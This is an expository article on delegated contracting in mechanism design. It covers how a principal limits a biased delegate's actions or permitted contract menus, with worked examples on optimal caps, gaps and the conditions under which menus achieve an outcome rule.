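# Delegation to an untrusted agent: steering outcomes by restricting contracts and menus

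## The three parties and what the principal controls

In delegated contracting, one party wants a certain result from a deal between two others but takes no part in the deal and leaves it to one of them. In the simplest case, an organisation's purchasing division buys from a supplier. Governments also cover patients through private insurers, and manufacturers reach buyers through shops. Economists treat the subject as part of mechanism design, the theory of how to choose rules for self-interested people who each know something the others do not.

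The principal is the head of the organisation, who sets the rules and pays for the goods from her budget. The delegate is the head of the division, who buys the goods from the agent, the supplier. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) models this arrangement. The delegate knows how useful the goods would be, and the supplier knows what they cost to make. The principal knows only how likely the different levels of usefulness and cost are.

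The supplier wants profit. The delegate and the principal both want more goods and less spending, but they weigh the two differently. Suppose one more unit is worth 10 to the delegate and 7 to the principal. If the supplier charges 9, the delegate will buy it, leaving the principal 2 worse off. The delegate's bias is the difference between the two valuations, which here is 3. He may be biased because he ignores the principal's other uses for the money, or for a worse reason, such as kickbacks.

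The principal moves only once, at the start, when she decides what the agent may offer the supplier. The agent then learns how great the need is and chooses an offer to make to the supplier, or makes none. The supplier, which knows its own cost, accepts an option from the offer or declines.

### What "few resources" means

The principal cannot mediate, that is, collect information from both sides and then set the terms herself. She also cannot be present when they negotiate. She may be unable to pay the delegate. In the purchasing model, no money passes between them, so she cannot reward him for spending less. She may also know little about the need, the costs or the delegate.

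Without some such limit, there would be no reason to delegate. Mookherjee (2009) explains why in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of economic theories of management. In the standard theory, an owner can match the results of any division of authority by having everyone report to her and then issuing instructions, so a theory of managers has to begin with something the owner cannot do. Economists have proposed different limits of this kind. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, cap the number of contingencies that any contract may list. They observe that without any such limit, delegation at best equals central control and often does worse.

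The principal keeps the power to set an enforceable rule in advance. She doesn't need to hear the other parties negotiate, but any offer outside the rule must have no force. Thereze and Vaidya therefore assume that she can observe and regulate offers, even though she cannot intervene between the parties. This gives her real power, which takes resources to exercise in practice.

Public purchasing in Punjab, Pakistan, gives an idea of the cost. Officers there buy goods such as paper and cleaning products for government offices. For most purchases they must get three quotes and take the cheapest, and the separate Accountant General's office checks the paperwork before it releases payment. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) report a two-year experiment with 600 of these officers. Some received about $1,000 in cash that they could spend without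 prior approval, and a fixed checklist of the documents the examiners could demand. Prices fell by 9 per cent on average, with no loss of quality. The change cut prices by up to 20 per cent where examiners had been holding payments back until the end of the financial year, but had no effect where they had been approving payments promptly.

The experiment changed who controlled the paperwork, not which deals the officers could strike, so it does not test what the best purchasing rule would be. But it does bear on enforcement, which the models mostly treat as free and exact. The Punjab government enforced its rules through people with aims of their own, and the officers had adapted to those people. Officers were far more likely to tell Bandiera and colleagues that incomplete documents would badly damage a career than that overpaying would. Money was not an easy substitute for rules either.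 Prizes of half a month's to two months' salary for good value lowered prices by 3 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The delegate may also be an AI system that buys or bargains for the principal under permissions set beforehand. The principal may then be unsure of the system's goals and abilities, as well as what it has learned about the deal.

### Types, menus and outcome rules

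A party's type is what that party privately knows, which here is the delegate's need or the supplier's cost. A contract is one outcome on which the delegate and the agent can agree, such as ten desks for 4,000 dollars. A menu is a set of contracts from which the agent picks one or declines. The principal's rule is the collection of menus that the delegate may offer, which makes up the delegate's contracting rights. For example, a rule that allows any menu in which no desk costs more than 500 dollars gives the delegate a very large collection, while a rule that allows only the offer of ten desks for 4,000 dollars gives him one menu with one contract.

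If no one signs, a default outcome follows, usually no goods and no payment. A party's outside option is what it gets from the default.

An outcome rule, or "social choice function", assigns an outcome to each combination of types, such as a particular quantity and price when the need is great and the cost is low. It specifies the outcomes but not how to bring them about. The principal may prefer a particular outcome rule, but she cannot impose it directly because she does not see the types on which it depends. The parties have to reveal them through their reports or choices, and they will do so only if it suits them.

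Four conditions make "if it suits them" precise. The outcome rule is $Y$, party $i$'s type is $\theta_i$, and the other party's type is $\theta_j$. Party $i$'s payoff, $u_i(x,\theta_i)$, depends only on the outcome $x$ and its own type, an assumption known as private values. The default outcome is $o$.

Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) means that telling the truth is best on average, given one's beliefs about the other party's type. For every false report $\theta_i'$,

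$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(Y(\theta_i,\theta_j),\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(Y(\theta_i',\theta_j),\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\right].$$

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) means that telling the truth is best whatever the other party's type is. The averages disappear, and the inequality has to hold for every $\theta_i'$ and every $\theta_j$:

$$u_i(Y(\theta_i,\theta_j),\theta_i)\;\ge\;u_i(Y(\theta_i',\theta_j),\theta_i).$$

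Interim participation means that taking part is worthwhile on average, for a party that knows its own type but not the other's:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(Y(\theta_i,\theta_j),\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\right]\;\ge\;u_i(o,\theta_i).$$

Ex-post participation means that taking part is worthwhile even after the other party's type is known, so again the inequality must hold for every $\theta_j$:

$$u_i(Y(\theta_i,\theta_j),\theta_i)\;\ge\;u_i(o,\theta_i).$$

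Whatever holds in every case also holds on average, so DSIC implies BIC and ex-post participation implies interim participation. The reverse fails, as this example shows. Suppose a supplier's cost of filling an order is either 2 or 6, and the division's need is equally likely to be ordinary or urgent. If the need is ordinary, the outcome rule gives a low-cost supplier the order at a price of 4 and a high-cost supplier nothing. If the need is urgent, it gives a low-cost supplier the order at 6 and a high-cost supplier the order at 7.

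A low-cost supplier that reports its cost truthfully earns 2 when the need is ordinary and 4 when it is urgent, for an average of 3. If it claims a high cost, it earns 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5. It therefore tells the truth when it doesn't know the need, but claims a high cost if it learns that the need is urgent. A high-cost supplier never gains by lying. The outcome rule is therefore BIC for the supplier but not DSIC. Willingness to participate can also depend on what the supplier knows. A high-cost supplier that had to fill ordinary orders at 5 and urgent ones at 8 would lose 1 or gain 2. It would sign up before learning the need, but would back out of ordinary orders if it could.

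### Reports and menus

A principal with ample resources would use a centralised mechanism, in which she takes reports from both parties and then chooses the outcome. There are endless ways to run one, including bids, haggling and sealed letters. We don't need to examine them all because of the revelation principle, which states that any equilibrium outcome of any such procedure can be reproduced by one in which the parties report their types and find it best to be truthful.

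The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, gives a short proof of the revelation principle. It starts with any procedure in equilibrium, where each party sends the message that is best for its type. In a new procedure, the parties report their types and the procedure sends those same messages for them. Lying about one's type now has the same effect as sending another type's message in the old procedure, which brought no gain. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (2014), by the pseudonymous badger, uses the example of a pay-your-bid auction in which every bidder bids 90 per cent of what the item is worth to him. In the truthful version, bidders report their values, and the one who reports the highest value gets the item and pays 90 per cent of that value.

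A principal using a centralised mechanism can implement an outcome rule exactly when the rule satisfies Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) and interim participation for both parties. This result underlies Mookherjee's puzzle. It lets us check the inequalities for these conditions instead of searching over procedures.

The principle guarantees that truthful reporting is one equilibrium, but the same procedure may have others with worse results. In the double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. This auction has infinitely many equilibria, which according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences range from the best attainable result to no gain at all. Thereze and Vaidya also count an outcome rule as achieved if some equilibrium produces it. So in this literature, saying that a principal can secure an outcome usually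 means that she can make it a stable way for the others to behave, though they may settle on a different equilibrium.

The taxation principle works in the other direction, from reports to menus. It says that a mechanism that faces only one informed party can be replaced by a menu. Suppose a buyer asks a supplier for its unit cost, orders 10 units for 50 if the answer is 3, and orders 4 units for 30 if the answer is 6. The buyer could get the same result by posting both contracts and letting the supplier choose. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, describe how economists use the revelation principle to find the best truthful mechanism, then use the taxation principle to convert it into a price schedule. Menus also work in settings where simple reports of type do not. When several principals deal with the same party, a contract that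 nobody ever picks can still matter, because having it on one principal's menu can deter a rival from making a more aggressive offer. A mechanism based only on reports of type cannot include such a contract.

Adding a delegate means there are two informed parties, and replacing central reports with menus is no longer without loss. In the example of the urgent order, the low-cost supplier reported honestly to the center because it did not yet know the level of need. If the delegate instead offers a menu for each level of need, the urgent menu lists the same order at prices of 6 and 7, and every supplier will choose 7. A menu suited to one type of delegate reveals that type to the agent before the agent chooses.

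Thereze and Vaidya exclude more elaborate procedures, in which the delegate's own report stays hidden until the supplier has committed itself, because the principal is not there to see that he runs them honestly. If such procedures were allowed, they note, she could recover everything that a centralised mechanism offers by giving him the right one and forbidding all others. With a menu, the supplier can check for itself, because it picks the contract and the delegate has no later step at which to alter the result.

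### Two questions

Which outcome rules can the principal secure by choosing the permitted menus, and how much does she lose because she cannot deal with both parties directly?

The loss has to be measured against the best a centralised mechanism could do, which is often less than perfect efficiency. badger gives the example of two housemates deciding whether to have a room painted for $300. Each has a private value for the result, equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $300. No procedure can paint the room exactly when their combined value exceeds the cost, cover the bill without a subsidy and leave neither housemate worse off for taking part. If telling the truth has to be each housemate's best choice only on average over the other's possible values, the best feasible procedure paints the room when the two values add up to more than $375. If telling the truth has to be best whatever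 the other's value is, the best feasible procedure paints the room when each value exceeds $150 and splits the cost.

The procedure that requires BIC for both housemates realises about 84 per cent of the possible gains, and the one that requires the stricter DSIC for both realises about 75 per cent. Thereze and Vaidya prove that a principal who works through menus needs DSIC for the agent but only BIC for the delegate. If one housemate had to make the other an offer from a permitted list, the best the principal could arrange would therefore lie between 75 and 84 per cent.

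## Limiting the actions a delegate may take

The problem of the head, the division and the supplier builds on an earlier, simpler problem without a supplier. The delegate chooses an action himself, and the principal, who cannot pay him, decides only which actions he may choose from. Economists call those actions the delegation set. Examples of rules that define one are a spending limit, a price ceiling, and the list of permissions for an AI system that buys for its owner. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis. He set it out again in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984).

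A principal who lets the delegate choose from a set of permitted actions would gain nothing by instead asking him what he knows and promising to act on his answer by a fixed formula. This follows from the taxation principle, because the delegate is the only informed party. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) therefore reduces the whole contracting problem to the choice of a set.

### The best cap

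In the standard example, the delegate's type is a number $s$, known as the state, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The principal wants the action $x$ to equal $s$ and loses $(x-s)^2$. The delegate wants it to equal $s+b$, where the bias $b$ lies between 0 and 1/2, and loses $(x-s-b)^2$.

If he has full freedom, he picks $s+b$ every time and she loses $b^2$. If she ignores him and fixes one action, her best choice is 1/2, which costs her 1/12 on average. A cap $c$ lies between these extremes. The delegate takes his favourite action as long as it is below the cap, and takes $c$ itself whenever the state exceeds $c-b$. Her expected loss is

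$$L(c)=b^2(c-b)+\int_{c-b}^{1}(c-s)^2\,ds=b^2(c-b)+\frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

The derivative is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, which is zero at $c=1-b$. Putting that cap back into the formula gives a loss of

$$b^2(1-2b)+\frac{2b^3}{3}=b^2-\frac{4b^3}{3}.$$

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with one fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.0833 |
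| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.04 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.09 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.16 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.25 | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.3 or 0.4, the principal would rather decide alone than give the delegate full freedom, but she does even better by letting him decide under a cap. At 0.5, the cap is so low that he always chooses it, so she gains nothing from his knowledge. A floor would not help at any bias, because he already goes too high.

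The best cap is the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the cap was binding. Ball and Gao (2023) give this interpretation in *Benefiting from Bias* for distributions other than the uniform one. With a bias of 0.2, the cap binds when the state is above 0.6. Those states average 0.8, so the cap is 0.8. It is still wrong in most individual cases. When the state is 1, for example, the principal wants 1 and the delegate wants 1.2, but the cap limits the action to 0.8. She cannot make an exception for such cases because the delegate would use the higher actions too often, as Kleiner (2022) points out in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*.

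### When a gap does better

So far the principal has chosen only among caps. She could also forbid actions in the middle of the range, or permit only a few separate ones. Holmström proved that neither restriction improves on the best cap in the standard example, and a short calculation shows why.

If the principal forbids a stretch of actions of width $w$ in the middle of the range, a delegate whose favourite action lies in that stretch moves to the nearer end. He moves down as often as up, so his actions stay just as biased on average. They also become less precise, which adds $w^2/12$ to her average loss over the states where his favourite is forbidden.

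The calculation changes if the principal wants the action to respond more strongly to the state than the delegate does. Let him want $s$ and let her want $as+k$, where $a$ measures how strongly she wants the action to respond. The gap still costs her $w^2/12$ in precision. But it also pushes him down when the state is lower and up when it is higher, which is the direction she wants, and that is worth $(a-1)w^2/12$. The net change in her loss is

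$$\frac{(2-a)\,w^2}{12},$$

so a gap helps exactly when $a$ is greater than 2.

Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that when the two sides disagree enough, the best rule makes the action jump. With $a=3$ and $k=-1$, the principal wants $3s-1$. She does best to permit only two actions, $-0.25$ and $1.25$, both outside the range the delegate would choose from if free. He takes the lower one when the state is below 1/2 and the higher one otherwise. Her loss is 0.19, against 0.33 with full freedom and 0.75 with one fixed action. The delegate would have preferred not to be consulted, since his loss rises from 0.08 under the fixed action to 0.27. Melumad and Shibano state as a general result that, with enough disagreement, communication benefits the uninformed decision maker and harms the informed party.

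A gap in the permitted actions can even remove the principal's loss entirely. In an example from Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, her ideal action is 0 when the state is below 1/2 and 1 when it is above, while the delegate wants the action to match the state. If she permits only 0 and 1, he picks the nearer one, which is always her ideal. If she left him free to choose any action, her loss would be 1/12. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, solve a version in which her ideal rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the state goes from 3/8 to 5/8. She then permits all actions up to about 0.07 and from about 0.93. These narrow bands at the ends are a compromise for the middle states, where 0 and 1 are both too extreme for her.

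Alonso and Matouschek turned the comparison between gaps and intervals into a test for any distribution of states and any pattern of bias, with quadratic losses. It uses a quantity they call the backward bias,

$$T(s)=F(s)\left(x_D(s)-\mathbb{E}\left[x_P(z)\mid z\le s\right]\right),$$

where $F(s)$ is the probability that the state is at most $s$, and $x_D$ and $x_P$ are the delegate's and the principal's favourite actions. It compares what he wants in a given state with what she wants on average over that state and all lower ones. If $T$ curves upwards throughout the relevant range, the best set is an interval or a single action, a result that *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) applies to a regulator. In the linear example the second derivative of $T$ is $2-a$, so the test gives the same threshold as the gap calculation.

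In 2013, Amador and Bagwell dropped the assumption of quadratic losses and applied their conditions to trade agreements, which often set a maximum tariff and let each government choose any tariff below it. They compare the curvature of the two parties' payoffs as the action moves away from its ideal. A principal who minds large errors much more than the delegate does is more likely to want to permit an interval of actions, because a gap in the permitted actions replaces many small errors with a mixture of large and small ones.

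Kleiner gives an easier test. If the bias is constant and the distribution of states is log-concave, as the uniform distribution and the bell curve are, the best set of permitted actions is an interval, which may be a single action. This covers many ordinary cases, but not a delegate who reacts too little to what he knows. That is the kind of delegate for whom a principal should consider banning moderate actions.

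All these results assume that the delegate already knows the state. In Ball and Gao's model, he can learn it only by making an effort that may fail. A gap in the permitted actions can then also motivate him to learn. If the bias is 0.1, a delegate who has learned nothing wants 0.6, so banning actions around 0.6 gives him more reason to find out the state. If he fails, he may have to settle for something like 0.5, which is what the principal would choose without information. If the delegate were unbiased, banning the action he wants when uninformed would hurt the principal as much as him, because she would want the same action. Depending on how hard the state is to learn, she may therefore prefer a slightly biased delegate to one who shares her aims exactly.

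### Several decisions at once

A delegate often has more than one decision to make. A division spends on several projects, for example, and a legislature asks an agency to write many rules. The principal can often do better by tying these decisions together than by taking the simpler approach of capping each one separately.

Kleiner takes two copies of the standard example, with independent states and the same bias in each. If the bias is 1/2 or more, capping each action separately leaves the delegate no discretion, and the principal loses 1/12 on each decision. But the principal and the delegate agree on how much larger one action should be than the other, and disagree only about their sum. The best rule fixes the sum at 1, which is what the principal wants on average, and lets the delegate choose the split. This reduces her total loss from 1/6 to 1/12, however large the bias is.

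That simple rule stops being optimal once the bias drops below 1/2. The best set then has a curved boundary, so the rate at which the delegate can trade one action for the other varies along it. Kleiner proves that no convex set is optimal in this range. (A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, as an interval or a plain budget does.) This holds even though the states are uniform, the losses quadratic and the bias constant, the same assumptions under which Holmström's interval was optimal.

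Intervals work well in one dimension because the principal can only allow more or less of one thing. With two decisions, she can concede something on one in return for restraint on the other, and the best trade depends on the details of the distribution. Lotteries can also become useful. Kleiner shows that if the two sides agree about one decision and the principal cares little about it, every optimal rule makes that decision partly random. The risk bothers the delegate more than it bothers her, so she can use it to discourage him from asking for too much on the other decision.

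Having more than one decision complicates the rule even when the state is a single number. Koessler and Martimort (2012) studied two decisions that depend on the same state and found that the best rule is no longer just an interval for each.

Simple rules can work again if the principal accepts less than the exact optimum. Frankel (2014) considered a principal who knows how the states are distributed but not what the delegate wants, and who judges a rule by its worst result. According to *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), the best rules in that setting include rankings, budgets and quotas. For instance, the delegate might rank ten projects, with each place in the ranking receiving a fixed sum. Kleiner also reports Frankel's later finding that, when there are many independent decisions, limiting a weighted sum of the actions brings the average loss per decision close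 to zero. For both results, the principal must know something about the distribution. McGovern and colleagues find that, in their setting, a principal who knows nothing about it gains nothing from linking decisions.

### Restricting information instead of actions

A principal can also influence a decision by controlling what the other party knows. For example, a school cannot tell employers whom to hire, but it can choose how much its grades reveal about its students. Economists call this the persuasion problem, and Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025) show that it is the delegation problem in another form.

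The translation swaps actions and states. In delegation, the principal chooses which actions to permit. In persuasion, she divides the states into bands and reveals only which band contains the true state. A range of permitted actions corresponds to a range of states that she reveals exactly, and a gap corresponds to a band whose states she lumps together. A cap therefore corresponds to a school reporting exact marks up to 80 and giving everyone above that an A.

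The payoffs have to change along with the roles, because with the same payoffs the two instruments generally produce different behaviour. Suppose someone wants his action to match the state. If he learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses 1/6 when it is below and 2/3 when it is above. If he knows the state but may choose only between 1/6 and 2/3, he switches at their midpoint, 5/12. So a principal cannot simply replace limits on the agent's actions with limits on his information. The equivalence still helps her solve either problem, because a solution to one yields a solution to its counterpart. However, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk consider only bands of neighbouring states, and Kleiner notes that the equivalence fails when the actions and states have several dimensions.

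Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use it to solve a well-known problem in regulation. A monopolist knows its own costs, and a regulator who cares about both the public and the firm can restrict the firm's prices but cannot pay it. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the best rule is a price cap.

### A delegate who needs someone's agreement

Alonso and Matouschek studied the same monopolist without the right to close down, so their rule sometimes forced it to sell at a loss. Amador and Bagwell added that right in 2022. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk find that it raises the optimal price cap, because a firm with high costs may close down if the cap is tight. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a related case, in which one side proposes a set of actions and the other picks one or keeps the status quo. An interval is again optimal if the distribution of the second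 side's preferences is log-concave.

In these models, the party with the right to refuse is also the only one with private information. A purchasing division, by contrast, knows what is needed, but the supplier knows the cost and can refuse the order. While a delegate in the standard example who chooses 0.8 gets 0.8, a division that wants 80 desks gets them only if the supplier agrees, and it does not know in advance what price the supplier will accept.

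A cap on quantity also doesn't specify how the division may seek that price. The division could make one offer for 80 desks or list several quantities at different prices, and either approach may reveal how badly it needs the desks. The principal therefore has to decide which menus to permit, and a menu is much more complicated than a number between 0 and 1.

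## Limiting the menus a delegate may offer: what can be achieved

A principal who restricts menus has far more rules to choose from than one who restricts actions. Ten possible contracts make 1,023 different menus, and the number of collections of menus she could allow has 308 digits. Thereze and Vaidya show that she can check the outcome rule she wants against four conditions on truth-telling and participation instead of searching through these collections. Menus can secure the rule only if the rule meets all four conditions, and in that case a simple recipe gives her the menus to allow.

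In the model, the principal first fixes the contracting rights. The delegate then learns his type and either offers an allowed menu or opts out. If he offers a menu, the agent picks a contract from it or declines.

Thereze and Vaidya look for an equilibrium of the last two steps. The agent picks the contract that is best for it from any menu, given what it believes about the delegate. The delegate offers the menu that is best for him, given how each type of agent will respond. The agent forms its belief from the menu it is offered, using Bayes' rule whenever some type of delegate would have offered that menu. This analysis does not depend on the principal's preferences. The theorem identifies which outcome rules are available, and the principal then picks the one she likes best.

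### Two versions of a good

A small example shows what the principal loses by working through menus. A division needs one unit of a good, which a supplier makes in two versions, A and B. Everyone knows that either version costs the supplier 4. Only the delegate knows how much he values them, and he is equally likely to be a high type or a low type.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a high-type delegate | 12 | 5 |
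| Value to a low-type delegate | 5 | 4 |
| Supplier's cost | 4 | 4 |
| Best price in a centralised mechanism | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| Best price through the delegate | 5 | 4 |

The delegate's payoff is his value minus the price. The principal wants a high type to get A and a low type to get B, at the lowest possible average price. No money passes between her and the delegate.

If she set no rule, he would buy A for 4 every time. That gives a high type 8 instead of 1, and a low type 1 instead of 0. To make a low type choose B, she has to make A cost at least 1 more than B. A high type still prefers A if the gap is at most 7.

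In a centralised mechanism, the principal can have the supplier sign before the supplier learns which version the delegate needs. The supplier will agree if the two prices average at least 4, so the principal sets 4.50 for A and 3.50 for B. The supplier loses 0.50 when the order is for B and gains 0.50 when it is for A.

These prices don't work if the delegate has to offer them himself. A supplier that sees an offer to buy B for 3.50 knows it will lose money and declines. Putting both versions on one menu doesn't help, because the supplier would always choose to sell A for 4.50. Each price therefore has to cover the cost of 4. With B at 4, the price of A has to be 5, which brings the average to 4.50.

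The principal pays 12.5 per cent more, and the supplier keeps the difference as profit on A. The principal's rule has to forbid the delegate from buying A for 4, even though the supplier would accept that price, because a low type would then buy A too. If she could charge the delegate's budget 1 for every A he orders, she could pay the supplier 4 for either version and lose nothing. The example rules out such charges, so she can make A less attractive to the delegate only by having him overpay for it.

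### The theorem and its proof

An outcome rule $Y$ is achievable through a delegate exactly when it satisfies

- BIC and interim participation for the delegate, and
- DSIC and ex-post participation for the agent.

Let $\theta_1$ be the delegate's type and $\theta_2$ the agent's. The proof has two directions.

Suppose first that some contracting rights have an equilibrium that produces $Y$. A delegate of type $\theta_1$ could offer the menu that another type, $\theta_1'$, offers. The agent sees only the menu, so it would respond as it does to $\theta_1'$, and the outcome would be $Y(\theta_1',\theta_2)$ for each agent type $\theta_2$. In equilibrium, the delegate doesn't gain from this on average, so $Y$ satisfies BIC for him. He doesn't gain on average from opting out either, so $Y$ also satisfies interim participation. These conditions only need to hold on average over the agent's types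 because the delegate has to choose a menu before the agent responds.

Now take a menu that a delegate of type $\theta_1$ offers. An agent of type $\theta_2$ picks $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ from it, and an agent of type $\theta_2'$ picks $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2')$. Both contracts are on the same menu, so the first agent could have picked the second agent's contract. It compares the two using its belief about the delegate. But with private values, its payoff from a contract doesn't depend on the delegate's type, so the belief drops out, leaving

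$$u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\;\ge\;u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2'),\theta_2).$$

The same argument works for every $\theta_1$, which gives DSIC. The agent could also have declined, so

$$u_2(Y(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\;\ge\;u_2(o,\theta_2)$$

for every $\theta_1$ as well, which is ex-post participation.

The principal can't avoid the stricter conditions by having several types of delegate offer the same menu to hide their types from the agent. An agent of a given type would pick the same contract from that menu whichever delegate it faced. The delegate can therefore hide his type only where the outcome doesn't depend on it, and there the principal gains nothing from hiding it.

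For the other direction, suppose that $Y$ satisfies all four conditions. The principal builds one menu for each type of delegate by collecting every outcome that $Y$ assigns to that type as the agent's type varies:

$$C^{\theta_1}=\{\,Y(\theta_1,\theta_2):\theta_2\in\Theta_2\,\}.$$

Here $\Theta_2$ is the set of the agent's types that can occur together with $\theta_1$. She permits only these menus.

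An agent of type $\theta_2$ offered the menu $C^{\theta_1}$ can do no better than pick $Y(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. Every other contract on the menu is one that $Y$ assigns to some other type of agent, and by DSIC the agent doesn't prefer any of those. By ex-post participation, it doesn't prefer to decline either. Both hold whatever the agent believes about the delegate, so the delegate knows that offering $C^{\theta_1'}$ will lead to $Y(\theta_1',\theta_2)$. By BIC, the menu built for his own type is his best offer, and by interim participation it is at least as good for him as opting out. Each type of delegate therefore offers his own menu, each type of agent picks the contract meant for it, and the result is $Y$.

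In the two-version example, the supplier has only one type, so each menu contains a single contract, either A for 5 or B for 4. If the supplier had several possible costs, each menu would usually contain several contracts.

### Which of the agent's conditions is costly

Under the theorem, the agent's participation and truth-telling conditions are both stricter than in a centralised mechanism. In the two-version example, only the stricter participation condition matters, because the supplier has no private information to lie about. When payments are flexible, the stricter truth-telling condition often does not reduce what the principal can achieve.

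In the earlier example of the urgent order, a supplier with a cost of 2 got 4 for an ordinary order and 6 for an urgent one, while a supplier with a cost of 6 got only urgent orders, at 7. Menus cannot implement this rule, because the low-cost supplier would also choose 7 when the need is urgent.

Suppose the principal instead permits two menus, one with an order at 3 and the other with an order at 7. The delegate offers 3 when the need is ordinary, and only a low-cost supplier accepts. He offers 7 when the need is urgent, and both types accept. A low-cost supplier now earns 1 or 5 instead of 2 or 4, so it still averages 3. A high-cost supplier earns the same as before. The division gets the same orders at the same average price, and the supplier gains nothing by lying about its cost.

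The delegate must also want to offer the right menu. He does if, for example, the two costs are equally likely and the order is worth 8 to him when the need is ordinary and 15 when it is urgent. When the need is ordinary, he earns 2.50 on average by offering 3 and 1 by offering 7. When it is urgent, he earns 6 on average by offering 3 and 8 by offering 7.

*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2013) cites two earlier papers that established a general version of this exchange. When payoffs are linear and types are independent, a rule that is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) has a counterpart that is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). The principal's main worry in such settings is that the agent may walk away after learning from the offer what kind of deal it is in.

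### If the delegate could run any procedure

The principal would avoid her loss if she could give the delegate the right procedure and forbid all others. In the two-version example, the supplier signs an agreement to deliver whichever version the delegate names afterwards, at a price of 4.50 for A and 3.50 for B. Since the principal permits no other offer, the supplier learns nothing from receiving this one. It signs, the delegate names the version he needs, and the average price returns to 4.

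Thereze and Vaidya's main defence of menus, that the agent can check on the delegate, is weak here. The supplier can read both prices in the agreement, and the principal needs only a court that will enforce the deal when the delegate asks for B. Such agreements exist in practice. *The Informed Principal with Agent Moral Hazard* (Clark, 2021) studies contracts that let the party who proposed them make a choice later. Publishers, for instance, often sign authors to contracts with several options on publication and copyright, and an employer may hire someone without fixing every task in advance.

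The defence is stronger when the agent has private information too. Suppose the agent is a supplier who first commits to one of several price plans, and the delegate then states how urgent the need is. The supplier's choice tells the delegate something about its cost, so he will report the need honestly only if honesty is best for him whatever that cost is. The stricter condition now applies to the delegate instead of the agent. To avoid it for both, someone has to guarantee that each report stays hidden until the other is fixed. A delegate who collects the sealed reports cannot guarantee this, because he could open the supplier's before writing his own.

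Menus have another advantage, which Thereze and Vaidya call strategic simplicity. The agent doesn't need to form any view of the delegate, and the delegate has to estimate the agent's type but not what the agent thinks about him. Thereze and Vaidya consider this especially useful when a large firm deals with an individual consumer, who may be much less sophisticated.

Simplicity also makes leaks harmless. The theorem's conditions hold even if the agent knows the delegate's type, so a rumour about the delegate's needs doesn't affect the result. The agreement with two prices is more fragile, because a supplier that hears in advance that the order will be for B has a strong reason not to sign.

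### When the agent cares about what the delegate knows

With private values, the agent can judge a contract without knowing the delegate's type. A supplier of desks usually can, but a contractor clearing a building site cannot if only the delegate knows whether the soil is polluted.

Suppose the work costs the contractor 2 on clean soil and 6 on polluted soil, and the two are equally likely. The principal permits only the offer to clear the site for 5. The contractor expects a cost of 4 and accepts, although it will lose 1 if the soil is polluted. The principal has secured an outcome rule that violates ex-post participation, which would be impossible with private values. The proof for that case fails here because the contractor's payoff from the job now depends on the soil, so the agent's belief no longer drops out.

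If the delegate can choose among offers, his choice also reveals information. Clark gives the example of a firm that knows whether a task is good or poor and wants to hire someone to do it. The firm lets the employee keep all the profit in return for a fixed fee. If the employee knew the quality of the task, the fee would be 8 for a good task and 2 for a poor one. If the employee can't tell the difference, a firm with a poor task would also charge 8, so these two fees cannot be an equilibrium.

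Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, worked out which outcomes are possible in equilibrium when an informed party proposes a contract under such conditions. Their benchmark is the best that each type of proposer could get from contracts the agent would accept whatever it believed about the proposer. The possible equilibrium outcomes are those that give every type at least its benchmark. There may be many, and which one occurs depends on how the agent interprets each offer.

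Thereze and Vaidya's second theorem covers a middle case. They split each party's information into a part that matters to both parties and a part that matters only to the party that holds it. Let $\theta_1^c$ be the part of the delegate's information that matters to both. If the agent already knows it, so that

$$\theta_1^c=\omega(\theta_2)$$

for some function $\omega$, then the original theorem holds without any change. The agent may still learn something from the menu, but nothing that affects its payoff. In the proof, its payoff from a contract $x$ becomes $u_2(x,\theta_2,\omega(\theta_2))$, which again doesn't depend on its beliefs. The delegate's payoff may depend on the agent's type, since he was already averaging over it.

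Many credit and insurance problems fit this condition. A lender worries about how risky a borrower is. The borrower knows the risk and, once quoted an interest rate, has no reason to care about the lender's costs. The building site example doesn't fit, because there the delegate knows more than the contractor about something that affects the contractor's costs.

### Several agents and random outcomes

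A delegate may also deal with several agents at once, as an auction house does when it sells a painting for an artist. A menu of contracts is not enough in this case, because the outcome depends on what all the agents do. Thereze and Vaidya replace the menu with a procedure in which each agent chooses an action and these actions alone determine the outcome. The delegate picks the procedure and has no influence after that.

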